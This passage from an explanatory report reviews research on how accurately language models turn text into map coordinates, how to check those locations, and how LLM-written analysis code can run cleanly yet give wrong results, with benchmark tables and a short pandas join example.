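A lookup also leaves a record, which an analyst can check more easily than coordinates recalled from training. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) describes an agent that searches GeoNames, selects an entry and notes the context for its choice. The paper acknowledges that the agent inherits the biases of GeoNames.

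RACCOON, the system that Lin and colleagues built, gives the model a shortlist:

1. GPT-4o-mini infers which country each place name refers to.
2. A search engine finds matching entries in GeoNames.
3. The software sorts the matches by population and keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o-mini reads the news article and the shortlist, then gives the coordinates.

One test of RACCOON used 588 articles from local and national newspapers. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) notes that 41% of the place names in this collection refer to small local places. RACCOON's mean error was 284 km, worse than the 204 km for GPT-4o-mini without the shortlist.

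However, the model on its own returned usable answers for only 2,964 of the 4,463 place names, compared with 4,439 for RACCOON. If missing answers count as misses, RACCOON put 84% of the names within 161 km and the model alone 60%. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because RACCOON received a list of the place names while the model alone had to find them in the articles.

Lin and colleagues' error analysis helps explain RACCOON's higher mean. When the right place was missing from the shortlist, RACCOON's answer could be completely wrong, whereas the model alone was good at finding the general area. Sorting by population makes small places with common names more likely to be missing from the shortlist. On the newspaper articles, RACCOON did better without the sorting.

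Some place names are missing from gazetteers. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) checked place names from New Zealand specimen records against three gazetteers. They estimate that about 2% of the descriptions in those records contain a name missing from all three. One such name is "Cabstand", a road junction on the Banks Peninsula.

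### Working it out from nearby places

A model can still locate such a place if the text relates it to places with known positions. Masis and O'Connor tested this with the same 1,000 Wikipedia places. This time they withheld the name and gave the models a description of each place, with or without the coordinates of the other places it mentioned. The table shows the mean errors when the models had to return a box:

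| Model | Name and country only | Description only | Description and coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 333 km | 115 km | 36 km |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 222 km | 120 km | 83 km |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 264 km | 69 km | 92 km |

The gap between the first and last columns probably exaggerates how much better models are at working out positions than at recalling them. The supplied coordinates usually belong to places next to the target or containing it, so the model starts close to the answer. Comparing the model's answers with the midpoint of the supplied coordinates would test its reasoning better, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

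In many answers, the models simply used the highest and lowest latitudes and longitudes in the prompt as the edges of the bounding box, so the boxes tended to be too large.

The description alone also helped a lot, since it names the neighbouring places. Adding coordinates (the difference between the last two columns) helped Qwen considerably and Llama 3.3 somewhat, but Llama 3.1 405B did worse with them.

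These tests took coordinates from the correct OpenStreetMap entries, so the lookup was effectively perfect. A real map service has to choose between places with the same name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Masis and O'Connor fine-tuned for this task, had a mean error of 28 km with this lookup and 152 km with coordinates from Google Maps.

Yet the overlap between the model's boxes and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.208 to 0.196. So most answers were probably about as good as before, while a few wrong lookups led the model to place boxes very far from the true locations. An analyst could catch some of these errors by checking that all the places mentioned in a description are reasonably close together.

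Language models were even worse at recalling the coordinates of the mentioned places. When a fine-tuned Qwen3 14B did the reasoning, the mean error was 241 km with coordinates from Google Maps and 628 km with coordinates from another language model.

### A formula against GPT-5.1

In the 2026 study of specimen records, Fernando and colleagues compared a language model with a conventional statistical method on the same evidence. They chose 365 places with known positions and hid their names. For each place, they had at least three descriptions of specimen sites, with coordinates. For example, if someone collected a plant "1 km east of Kauangaroa", Kauangaroa should be about 1 km west of that plant's coordinates.

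GPT-5.1 received the descriptions and coordinates in a prompt. The statistical method gave every candidate position a score for each description and chose the position with the highest total. For a candidate at distance $d$ from the specimen site, the scores were:

$$\text{"near":}\quad -\frac{d}{14} \qquad\qquad \text{direction only:}\quad -\frac{\Delta\theta^2}{2\times 47^2}$$

$$\text{direction and distance:}\quad -\frac{\Delta\theta^2}{2\times 47^2}-\frac{(d-d_0)^2}{2\times 4^2}$$

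Here $\Delta\theta$ is the number of degrees between the candidate's direction and the one in the description, $d_0$ is the stated distance, and all distances are in kilometres. In the Kauangaroa example, a candidate exactly 1 km west of the plant scores 0, a candidate 5 km west scores −0.5, and a candidate 1 km north scores about −1.8 because its direction is 90° off.

The statistical method had a median error of 1.43 km, compared with 1.80 km for GPT-5.1, and put 36% of the places within 1 km, compared with 28%. But GPT-5.1 had a lower mean error, 5.9 km compared with 9.0 km, so it made fewer or smaller extreme errors.

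Much of the difference came from descriptions that gave only a direction. "North of Kauangaroa" doesn't specify how far north, so the formula gives the same score to every point along a line. For places described only this way, the formula's median error was 5.3 km, while GPT-5.1's was 1.4 km. When descriptions gave both directions and distances, the formula was more accurate than GPT-5.1, with a median error of 0.7 km against 2.0 km.

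The formula had an advantage over GPT-5.1 because Fernando and colleagues set its constants (14, 47 and 4) using 1,204 other places from the same collection, whereas GPT-5.1 had no examples to learn from. But someone has to extract every direction and distance before using the formula, while GPT-5.1 worked from the raw text. An analyst with many similar descriptions could reasonably use the formula for those that give distances and a language model for those that give only directions.

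Both methods missed two places, Fog Peak and Rockdale, by more than 161 km. The coordinates in the specimen records were far from the gazetteer's positions for these names, so the records are probably wrong. These two places add at least 0.9 km to each method's mean error.

### Colonial land grants in Virginia

Old documents are a harder test, because many of the places they mention have changed names or disappeared. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (Mioduski, 2025) used summaries of land grants from 1695 to 1732. One summary describes 609 acres "on S. side of James River", whose boundary runs "to the Nottoway Path" and "to the Black Water Spring". The reference points were the centres of 43 grants that a local history project had mapped.

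| Method | Mean error (95% interval) | Median error | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, five calls pooled | 19.2 km (13.6–25.0) | 12.2 km | 15 of 43 |
| o3 | 23.4 km (17.4–29.3) | 14.3 km | 13 of 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.5 km (22.7–35.1) | 25.4 km | 9 of 43 |
| GPT-4.1 with lookup | 37.2 km (30.1–45.0) | 34.2 km | 7 of 43 |
| o4-mini with lookup | 37.6 km (30.9–45.0) | 33.6 km | 6 of 43 |
| o4-mini | 41.6 km (33.8–50.1) | 27.4 km | 3 of 43 |
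| Analyst's script | 71.4 km (59.1–85.1) | 60.2 km | 2 of 43 |
| Centre of the county | 80.3 km (66.0–95.9) | 70.5 km | 2 of 43 |

All of these language models did better than the analyst, who was one freelancer Mioduski hired. The freelancer spent about six hours writing and running a script that looked up place names in several gazetteers, and didn't read and map each grant by hand. The script was only slightly more accurate than placing each grant at the centre of its county. Mioduski says a professional can spend several hours on a single grant, so beating this automated lookup doesn't show that o3 would beat a careful historian.

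To get the pooled result, Mioduski sent each grant to o3 five times. If at least three answers formed a cluster, with neighbours within half a kilometre of each other, the software averaged that cluster. Otherwise it averaged all five. Pooling reduced the mean error from 23 to 19 km and brought two more grants within 10 km, but it cost about 20 cents per grant instead of 13.

The intervals for the single and pooled calls overlap, but the improvement could still be real because both methods placed the same grants. Still, 43 grants are too few to measure a 4 km gain precisely. Pooling can only reduce errors that vary between calls. If all five calls place a grant near the same wrong creek, their average will be near that creek too.

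Mioduski also checked whether o3 might have memorised who owned which land. Hiding the owners' names raised the pooled error only from 19.2 to 20.6 km, so the model can't have depended much on those names. The mapped grants may still have been in its training data, which this check wouldn't detect.

GPT-4.1's mean error rose from 28 km to 37 km when it could search Google's geocoding service. That service works best with modern place names, so a search for a vanished mill or parish can return a modern place with a similar name. An older lookup method in the same study matched "St. Paul's Parish" to the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km from the historical parish.

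Once a search returned a wrong place, later steps could build on the error. The model had a second tool that averaged several positions, and one bad position moved the average away from the grant. Mioduski calls this "cascading search bias". This bias is probably only part of the explanation, since GPT-4.1 used the averaging tool about once for every four grants. In many cases, the model may have accepted a bad search result over a better position it could have recalled.

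Lookup did help when it found the right place. On one grant, o3 alone was 9 km off, while GPT-4.1 with lookup was 1.5 km off. For o4-mini, lookup improved the mean error but worsened the median. An analyst working with historical texts should therefore test a model with and without lookup before choosing, and treat a modern match for an old name as tentative.

The reference points have errors of their own. In a check of 100 of the mapped grants, about one in ten was more than 5.9 km from its true position. If a reference point is 6 km off, a prediction that measures 10 km from it could be anywhere from 4 to 16 km from the grant. Some predictions will therefore be wrongly counted as within or beyond 10 km, so a difference of two grants between methods means little. The reference errors matter much less for the gap between o3 at 23 km and the analyst's script at 71 km.

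### Models trained on one area

Fine-tuning a small model on local examples can make it more accurate than a much larger general one. Fernando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 20,000 New Zealand specimen records. On 500 test descriptions, the fine-tuned model's median error was 3.8 km, about half of GPT-5's. It placed 31% of the descriptions within 1 km of the correct location, compared with at most 10% for GPT-5. But some of its errors were very large, which raised its mean error to 52 km, about the same as GPT-5's when the prompt named the region.

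Some of the gain may come from repeated sites, because people often collect several specimens in one spot and describe it in slightly different words. A random split can then put nearly identical records in both the training and test data. This may explain why a version trained on New York records had a median error of only 83 metres, which is more precise than many such descriptions allow. However, the New Zealand model also worked on records from two other collections in the country, with median errors no higher than about 8 km. A model trained only on Australian records did badly in New Zealand.

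*ReaGeo* (2026) takes this approach further with a model for Beijing, made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on searches and addresses from the map service Amap. The model turns an address directly into a geohash, a short code for a small area of the Earth's surface. Each extra character selects one of 32 smaller cells inside the previous one, and nine characters give a position to within about 2.4 metres. Geohashes suit language models because the model can produce the location one piece at a time, from coarse to fine.

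In a second round of training, the model received a reward for each answer, calculated from the error $D$ in metres:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sqrt{100}-\sqrt{D}}{1000}$$

Because the reward depends on the square root of the error, reducing an error from 100 metres to zero raises the reward 20 times as much as reducing one from 10,000 metres to 9,900. The training therefore puts most weight on making close answers more precise.

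| Method | Mean error, urban | Within 100 m, urban | Mean error, rural | Within 100 m, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaGeo | 120 m | 81.9% | 757 m | 58.1% |
| Address search with re-ranking | 163 m | 75.6% | 1,044 m | 51.4% |
| Tencent Maps | 204 m | 69.9% | 1,689 m | 32.8% |
| Baidu Maps | 348 m | 66.4% | 2,018 m | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-Max, not fine-tuned | 1,055 m | 0.0% | 6,548 m | 0.0% |

ReaGeo was the most accurate, but the test favoured it in two ways. Its training data covered the area around every test location, so it never had to place an address in an unfamiliar neighbourhood. The reference positions also came from Amap, the source of its training data, while Tencent and Baidu have their own databases. If their position for a building differed from Amap's, the difference was counted as their error.

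The figures for Qwen3-Max are also less certain than the others. All its percentages in the study match whole numbers of answers out of 59, so the developers probably tested it on far fewer than the 11,995 locations in each test set.

The developers then added phrases such as "200 meters south of" to the addresses and moved the reference points to match. ReaGeo's mean error in urban areas rose to 209 metres, and the share of its answers within 100 metres fell from 82% to 42%. Tencent Maps' share fell further, from 70% to 12%, and it may often have returned the original address without applying the added phrase.

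The developers trained and tested the same method on about 67,000 locations in Singapore. 66% of answers were within 100 metres of the correct location, but the mean error was 2.2 km. The developers expect a larger area to require a larger model.

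## Finding misplaced locations and deciding how much error is acceptable

A mean error of 2.2 km, as in Singapore, would hardly affect a map of countries, but it could send an ambulance to the wrong neighbourhood. An analyst therefore needs to decide how much error is acceptable for the intended use before checking a model's locations.

### Tolerance depends on the use

For a map of countries, each point only has to fall in the right country. The common 161 km threshold doesn't guarantee that. Munich is about 100 km from Innsbruck, so a model that put an Innsbruck post in Munich would pass, despite placing it in Germany instead of Austria. Fernando and colleagues treat the threshold as a measure of coarse regional accuracy and use 1 km as a stricter test.

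For a count by district, an error matters only if it moves a post across a boundary, which happens more often when districts are small. Suppose posts lie evenly across square districts with sides of length $L$, and every prediction is off by a distance $d$, no greater than $L$, in a random direction. The share of posts that land in the wrong district is

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{L} - \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{d}{L}\right)^2$$

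If posts were spread evenly, an error of 3 km would put about 4% of them in the wrong district when districts are 100 km across, and 35% when they are 10 km across. Real posts cluster in towns, so the true share could be higher or lower, but the same model can be accurate enough for counties and too inaccurate for city districts.

Sending an ambulance requires far more accuracy. Under eCFR's *911 Service*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, national mobile carriers must locate 80% of wireless emergency calls to within 50 metres or supply a validated street address, with the apartment number where necessary. The rule covers location data from phones, not places inferred from text, but it gives a sense of the accuracy emergencies require. Without map tools, the late-2026 models in the West Lafayette test fell far short of it.

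### What six decimal places tell an analyst

Models can return coordinates with six decimal places. *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler et al., 2016) equates the sixth decimal place of a degree to about 10 centimetres, but this precision doesn't indicate how close the point is to the real place.

Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, to six decimal places.

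| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, relative to the monument | 214 m north, 39 m east | 316 m north, 2–3 m east |
| Spread of answers, north–south | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Spread of answers, east–west | 32 m | 15 m |
| Overall error | 268 m | 317 m |

The distance from the monument to the average answer is the systematic error, which all the answers share. The spread around that average, measured here as a standard deviation, is the random error. The overall error (the root mean square error) combines the two. For GPT-4o,

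$$\sqrt{\underbrace{214^2 + 39^2}_{\text{systematic}} + \underbrace{153^2 + 32^2}_{\text{random}}} \approx 268 \text{ m}$$

Averaging all 100 answers would remove nearly all the random error but none of the systematic error. GPT-4o's error would fall from 268 to about 218 metres, while Gemini's would hardly change. Gemini's answers were misleadingly consistent, with about 95% of them within roughly 45 metres of their own average.

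Abbasi and colleagues suspect that famous landmarks north of the column, such as the Golden Roof, shifted the answers towards them. That is plausible, but one monument is too little evidence to establish it.

The reference coordinates in this test, 47.265556° north and 11.394167° east, are less precise than they look. They equal 47°15′56″ north and 11°23′39″ east, so they were probably converted from a position rounded to whole seconds. One second of latitude is about 31 metres. Rounding on this scale hardly affects errors of 300 metres, but it would matter in a test with a 10-metre threshold.

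Analysts should record a location's uncertainty separately from its coordinates. A post that mentions only "Innsbruck" might get the coordinates of the city centre and an uncertainty radius of 5 km. GeoJSON, a common format for map data, has no standard way to express this radius (Butler et al.), but an analyst can add it as an extra property of each point.

### Common failures and how to spot them

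A model that confuses two places with the same name usually puts the point in an unexpected country or far from the other places in the text. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* tested text encoders by having them match place mentions to descriptions of places. In a search for descriptions about Australia, one encoder ranked Nelson in New Zealand above every major Australian city. Restricting the search step by step through a hierarchy of places improved coarse placement but helped little with exact positions. Knowing the country also isn't enough to tell Newcastle upon Tyne from Newcastle-under-Lyme, since both are in England, more than 200 km apart.

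A model can also choose a place at the wrong level, such as a region instead of a country. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* gives two examples from its GeoNames agent. For "eastern South Sudan", the agent returned the state of Eastern Equatoria, while the reference answer was the whole country. For "Dar-fur", it returned North Darfur instead of the whole region. These errors look reasonable on a map, so to find them the analyst has to compare the type of database entry (country, state or town) with the wording of the text.

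**Swapped coordinates** are easier to spot. Swapping latitude and longitude moves Innsbruck about 5,200 km, to a point in the Gulf of Aden off Somalia. A range check misses this error because both numbers are still valid. Latitudes run from −90 to 90, so the check catches a swap only if the correct longitude is beyond 90° east or west, which is never the case in Europe or Africa.

Latitude and longitude get swapped partly because formats order them differently. GeoJSON puts longitude first, while web links in the "geo" format put latitude first. People also swap them. An example in one of Masis and O'Connor's prompts reverses the coordinates of the Champ de Mars in Paris, giving a longitude of 48.855 and a latitude of 2.296. Truong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes swapped the letters N and E when it converted coordinates to another format. In one case, this would move a point from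 Somalia to southern France.

A missing minus sign has similar effects. In 100 answers that Masis and O'Connor checked, Qwen3 14B made 15 sign errors when it worked from a description alone, but one when the prompt included the coordinates of the places mentioned.

Models often name a more prominent place nearby, which can also move a point across a boundary. When Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, it named Akure, a state capital about 35 km away. That answer would pass a test that allows 161 km of error, but it would make a count by state wrong, because Akure is in Ondo State and Emure-Ekiti is in neighbouring Ekiti State. Truong and colleagues mistakenly describe the state as correct.

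When a model converts text to coordinates, this failure shows up as many texts placed at exactly the same point, often a city centre. The centre may be the best available answer if the texts name only the city, but a count by neighbourhood would then wrongly assign all of them to the central neighbourhood.

The hardest error to spot is a place that has the right coordinates but isn't where the event happened. A report on a flood in Kenya might mention the US embassy in Nairobi or a Spanish aid agency. The coordinates for Nairobi and Spain could be perfect, so no map test would show that the flood was somewhere else, and someone has to read the text to find out.

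In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, a map of GPT-5's results would have greatly exaggerated Europe's part in the crises. Fewer than 2% of the real locations in the reports were in Europe, and 73% of the places GPT-5 marked there were wrong, compared with 17% of those it marked in Africa. Many of the wrong European locations were probably names of donors or institutions.

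A model asked to filter out mentions that don't refer to real locations can also flag many that do. The agent flagged 1,534 mentions, but human reviewers removed only 205 of them. Deleting every flagged mention automatically would have lost about 1,300 references to real places.

### Accuracy differs between regions

The same study compared the agent with an older rule-based system on 47 documents containing 969 place mentions. Precision here is calculated over the locations a system returned, and recall over all the reference locations.

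| | Agent | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact database entry: precision | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Exact database entry: recall | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Within 161 km: precision | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Within 161 km: recall | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Error rate at 161 km: Africa | 25% | 34% |
| Error rate at 161 km: Asia | 24% | 43% |
| Error rate at 161 km: Americas | 6% | 44% |
| Error rate at 161 km: Europe | 0% | 58% |

The agent was more accurate on every measure, but its error rate was still about four times as high in Africa as in the Americas. These error rates probably include places where the agent returned no location, because only 9% of the locations it returned were more than 161 km off.

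The European figure is much less certain than the others. If Europe's share of the 969 mentions was also below 2%, there were at most 19 European mentions. Even with no errors in 19 mentions, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%.

The study concludes that language models reduce geographic disparities, but its evidence is mixed. The gap between the best and worst income groups fell from 35 percentage points with the rules to 18 with the agent, while the gap between continents went from 24 points to 25. The agent reduced errors by 38 points in the Americas but only 9 in Africa.

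The annotators created the reference answers by reviewing the two systems' outputs, which may have made them more likely to accept a plausible wrong answer. The agent's instructions also told it to maximise accuracy within 100 miles, so its results may not show how well it would do if told to find the exact place.

Other tests without map tools also found regional gaps. When Truong and colleagues asked models to name the city at given coordinates, the models averaged 14.7% accuracy in North America, 4.5% in Africa and 2.6% in South Asia. Their accuracy at calculating distances varied much less between regions, which suggests that the models lack knowledge of some regions rather than the ability to work with coordinates there.

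In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), models were generally worse at reconstructing travel routes in the Global South. For Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, the gap between Africa and North America was as large as 50%. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, but most of the routes there were hiking trails in Bhutan. A region's result can therefore depend on a few places and may not apply to a particular district.

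### A checking routine

The first four steps can cover every location, while the fifth needs only a sample:

1. **Check the numbers.** Reject values outside the valid ranges, and treat coordinates of exactly 0, 0 as missing.
2. **Test the country and district.** Check that each point falls inside the boundaries that other evidence suggests.
3. **Look the point up in reverse.** Ask a map service what is at the coordinates, and compare the name and type of place with the text.
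4. **Map the results.** Inspect points far from the rest, and list the coordinates that occur most often.
5. **Check a sample by hand in each region.** Include texts for which the model returned no location.
6. **Leave a location blank when the evidence is too weak.** Write the rule before seeing the results.

GBIF, which collects records of where people have found species, uses the first two checks. It marks records as suspicious if their coordinates are invalid, out of range, exactly zero or outside the stated country. GBIF's *Occurrence issues and flags* explains that zeros often stand for missing coordinates. GBIF also uses the stated country to detect swapped coordinates and wrong signs, and flags the records it corrects.

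The country test works only if the country comes from separate evidence, such as a user's profile or a newspaper's home region. If a model mistakes Newcastle in England for the one in Australia, it may return "Australia" with matching coordinates, and the test would miss the error.

Reverse lookup needs a map service because language models are unreliable at it. The models that Truong and colleagues tested rarely named the right city, and they named the right country 59% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Abbasi and colleagues asked models which Austrian state contained each of 840 points. Even when the researchers took the most common of five answers, GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 86%. In the state of Salzburg, GPT-4o was right for only 47%.

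The hand check should sample each region separately, because a simple random sample of 200 locations would include only about four from a region with 2% of the data. With 100 locations from each region, the 95% interval is about 18% to 34% for an error rate of 25% and about 3% to 12% for an error rate of 6%, which is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one between Africa and the Americas. The checker should locate each place from the text before seeing the model's answer, and count an error only if it exceeds the tolerance for the intended use.

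A second model is a weaker check. *Catch-Up and Come Home* (2026) assigned countries to the locations that software developers had typed into their profiles, using a dictionary built with a language model and web search. To audit the dictionary, a language model gave its own answer for each sampled text without seeing the dictionary's. The study reports that the dictionary was correct for 97.6% of the texts and 99.7% of the users. The figure for users is higher because the errors were mostly in rare texts.

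But the auditing model saw only the text, so it couldn't resolve names that the text left ambiguous. The dictionary assigns "georgia" to the country because evidence from user accounts favoured the country over other meanings by about two to one. Up to a third of those users may therefore be somewhere else, such as the US state. A model that also interpreted "georgia" as the country would mark all of them as correctly located.

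The same study has a useful rule for texts that weren't in the dictionary. The software assigned a country only when at least three entries with the same beginning agreed on one. This assigned countries to about 5,200 more texts and left 138,000 unassigned because they were ambiguous, had too little support or weren't places.

The prompt also has to allow the model to leave a location blank. The humanitarian agent's instructions let it mark a place as having no match, but also required it to always return a valid entry and "get the closest one possible". A clearer rule for a district count would be to leave the district blank if the text fits places in two districts or the uncertainty radius is too large to tell them apart. The analyst can still keep the country if that is clear.

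Blanks can also bias the results, because villages and places with unusual spellings are harder to match than large cities, so the analyst should report the share of blanks in each region alongside the error rate. If the region is also unknown, the analyst can break the share down by something else, such as the language or source of the text.

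## Analysis code that runs but gives a wrong result

Once every post has a sentiment label and a district, a script turns them into a result. The script can be wrong even if every label and location is right. Some mistakes stop it with an error message, but silent errors let it finish and give a wrong result.

### Four levels at which code can be right

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether people in poorer districts are more negative, and asks a model for the share of negative posts in each district. The script can succeed or fail at four levels:

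1. **It runs.** Python reaches the last line without an error.
2. **It returns the expected format.** The table has one row per district and a share between 0 and 1.
3. **It computes what the analyst asked for.** The shares are correct for the posts and dates in the request.
4. **What the analyst asked for answers the question.** If a few very active accounts write most of the posts in poor districts, a correct share of posts says little about how negative the people there are.

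Software can check the first two levels. Checking the third requires a known answer from another source. The fourth depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis is meant to estimate. Here the estimand might be the average share of negative posts per person, which needs different code.

Data-analysis benchmarks mostly test the third level by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* states that each question in the benchmark has only one correct answer, so an answer based on a different but defensible choice counts as wrong.

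### An audit of 580 failed runs

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, audited the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that writes analysis code and checks its own work over several rounds. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fast, low-cost model, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks:

- **KramaBench** has 104 questions about large collections of messy files, in fields such as archaeology and wildfire research.
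- **DA-Code** has 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis.
- **DABStep** has 450 questions about a payments company's transactions and fees.

DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. These wrong results made up 42% of all the results it delivered. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it left out results that were partly wrong but earned some credit.

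Yan and colleagues sorted the silent errors into five categories. The examples here are invented:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | A study of 2025 includes posts from 2024 |
| Wrong transformation | A join duplicates the posts from some districts |
| Wrong calculation | The script averages district percentages when the request was for the overall percentage |
| Wrong output | The table lists the ten least negative districts instead of the ten most negative |
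| Fabricated or unsupported data | The script uses income figures that appear in none of the files |

The first two categories made up about 72% of DS-STAR's silent errors.

In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, which should give a table with five rows. The code did not specify which rows to match, so it paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced 25 rows, most of them meaningless. In another task, the code used an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables. One table had no match for a particular year, so the join dropped that year from the analysis.

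### Safety calculators that ran and were wrong

In some fields, a silent error can injure someone. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested what happens when construction workers ask a chatbot for a safety calculator and use the code without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a worker. Three older, smaller models each wrote a Python script for every request.

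| Model | Scripts that ran, of 150 | Of those, scripts with wrong safety logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 80 (56.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 (41.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 (35.3%) |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the most scripts that ran and also had the highest rate of silent failure. Three models are too few to show whether the two are linked.

One foreman asked whether some scaffold planks would hold two men. The script compared the combined weight of two 180-pound workers, 360 pounds, with a plank strength of 500 pounds and classed the planks as safe. US rules require a scaffold to support at least four times the intended load, which in this case is 1,440 pounds.

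A script for testing guardrails correctly reported that a rail was too weak, but its logic was wrong. The rules require a rail to withstand 890 newtons. The script compared an invented rail strength of 500 newtons with the weight of an invented 70 kg worker, about 687 newtons. With a 45 kg worker, it would have passed the same rail. Uddin counted this script as a silent failure, so the percentages include scripts with wrong logic even when their output was right.

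The rates depend heavily on the study's design. Many requests deliberately left out necessary information, and the models were instructed to fill in realistic values instead of asking for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the scripts without the text of the regulations. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts and agreed closely with its judgments, but neither was a safety specialist. The study is good evidence that this kind of failure was common in these conditions, but it doesn't give an error rate for a late-2026 model with a complete request.

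### How the strongest models do on data analysis

On KramaBench, the best models now score about as well as people. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same tools and instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82%, GPT-6 Astra 81% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 79%, compared with a published human score of 77%. Because there are only 104 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so these results don't show that the models are better than people.

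GPT-5.5 scored 22%, largely because it answered 89% of the questions without using a tool to look at the data. Across all seven models and five benchmarks, agents answered correctly 7% of the time without a tool and 44% of the time with one.

DABStep scores depend greatly on what the agent knows about the company's rules. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard questions in three ways:

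- With only the names and types of the columns, it got 37.0% right.
- With the company's manual pasted into the prompt, it got 50.3% right.
- With documentation that it could look up one entry at a time, it got 77.4% right.

Under one rule in the manual, an empty value in the fee table means that a fee applies to every case, not that the information is missing. Code that treats the value as missing will run and return a wrong fee. GPT-5.6 Sol's code included every necessary part of the fee-matching rule 4% of the time when the model had the manual in its prompt, and 98% of the time when it had the look-up documentation. Some of that gain may be due to the documentation's ready-made code for the rule, which the manual didn't have.

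The top validated entry on the leaderboard scored 89.95% on the hard questions. Its developers prepared functions in advance and checked them against the benchmark's correct answers. Ye notes that the rules allow this, and that just 12 question types make up half the benchmark. A score achieved this way is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new question. Adyen and Hugging Face have closed the validated ranking to new entries and announced a second version of the benchmark.

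The DA-Code results from Yan and colleagues go up to 52.9%, but they come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they don't show how the strongest late-2026 models would do. On a newer benchmark, *DataSpace* (2026), the best of six models, Grok 4.5, solved 66% of the 410 tasks, and all six models failed on 76.

Models do better on small programming exercises that spell out exactly what the code should do. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) tested models on 602 Python exercises, such as writing a function that produces a running total. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 90.5%, and even the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.0%.

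Arithmetic is rarely the problem in data analysis. Sourati and colleagues used several language models to identify what caused 790 wrong values. They attributed 40.5% to choosing the wrong part of the data, 26.4% to misusing documents or web pages, and 9.1% to the computation. The models agreed only moderately on the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain. But Yan and colleagues also found that wrong scope or selection was the most common silent error. An analyst with limited time should therefore check which data the script used before checking its formulas.

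### Checks that run alongside the agent

Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that can catch some of these errors while an agent is working. It works like this:

1. The agent submits each operation in a structured form. A query, for example, has to name its input tables and its output.
2. RADAR records what it learns about each table, such as the column names and the number of rows. When the agent inspects a column, RADAR also records its values, range and share of missing entries.
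3. Before running a query, RADAR compares it with these records. It rejects a query that uses a column found in none of the tables. It also rejects a join between two tables of several rows if the query doesn't specify how to pair them, unless the agent states that it wants every combination.
4. RADAR checks filters too. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the two valid values. It does this only when it has a complete list, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down.
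5. If a join or filter leaves no rows, RADAR inspects the values involved and reports what it finds. An empty result can be correct, so the agent decides whether to change the query.
6. Before accepting the final answer, RADAR checks that it has the right type and includes any required files.

In the ranking task, the third step stopped the join before it produced 25 rows, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

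With the same DeepSeek model, RADAR made 289 silent errors over the 1,054 tasks and failed to deliver a result on 24, while DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and failed to deliver on 84. The checks explain part of the improvement. With the checks, feedback and automatic repairs switched off, RADAR made 377 silent errors. It made 409 when Yan and colleagues left these on but removed most of the information that RADAR gathers from the files at the start.

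RADAR was much better at preventing some errors than others. Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, while wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect a join with no pairing rule, but it often can't determine which year or group of customers the question is about. Even with all its checks, 28% of the results RADAR delivered were silent errors.

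### A join error in a few lines

An analyst can make similar checks without a special system. This invented example joins six posts to a table of district incomes, using the Python library pandas:

```python
import pandas as pd

posts = pd.DataFrame({
    "id":       [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6],
    "district": ["A", "A", "B", "B", "C", "C"],
    "negative": [1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0]})

income = pd.DataFrame({
    "district": ["A", "B", "B"],
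    "year":     [2025, 2024, 2025],
    "income":   [30000, 24000, 25000]})

joined = posts.merge(income, on="district")

print(len(posts), len(joined))      # 6 and 6
print(posts["negative"].mean())     # 0.50
print(joined["negative"].mean())    # 0.83
print(joined["id"].nunique())       # 4
```

The code runs, and the table has six rows before and after the join. But the share of negative posts has risen from 50% to 83%.

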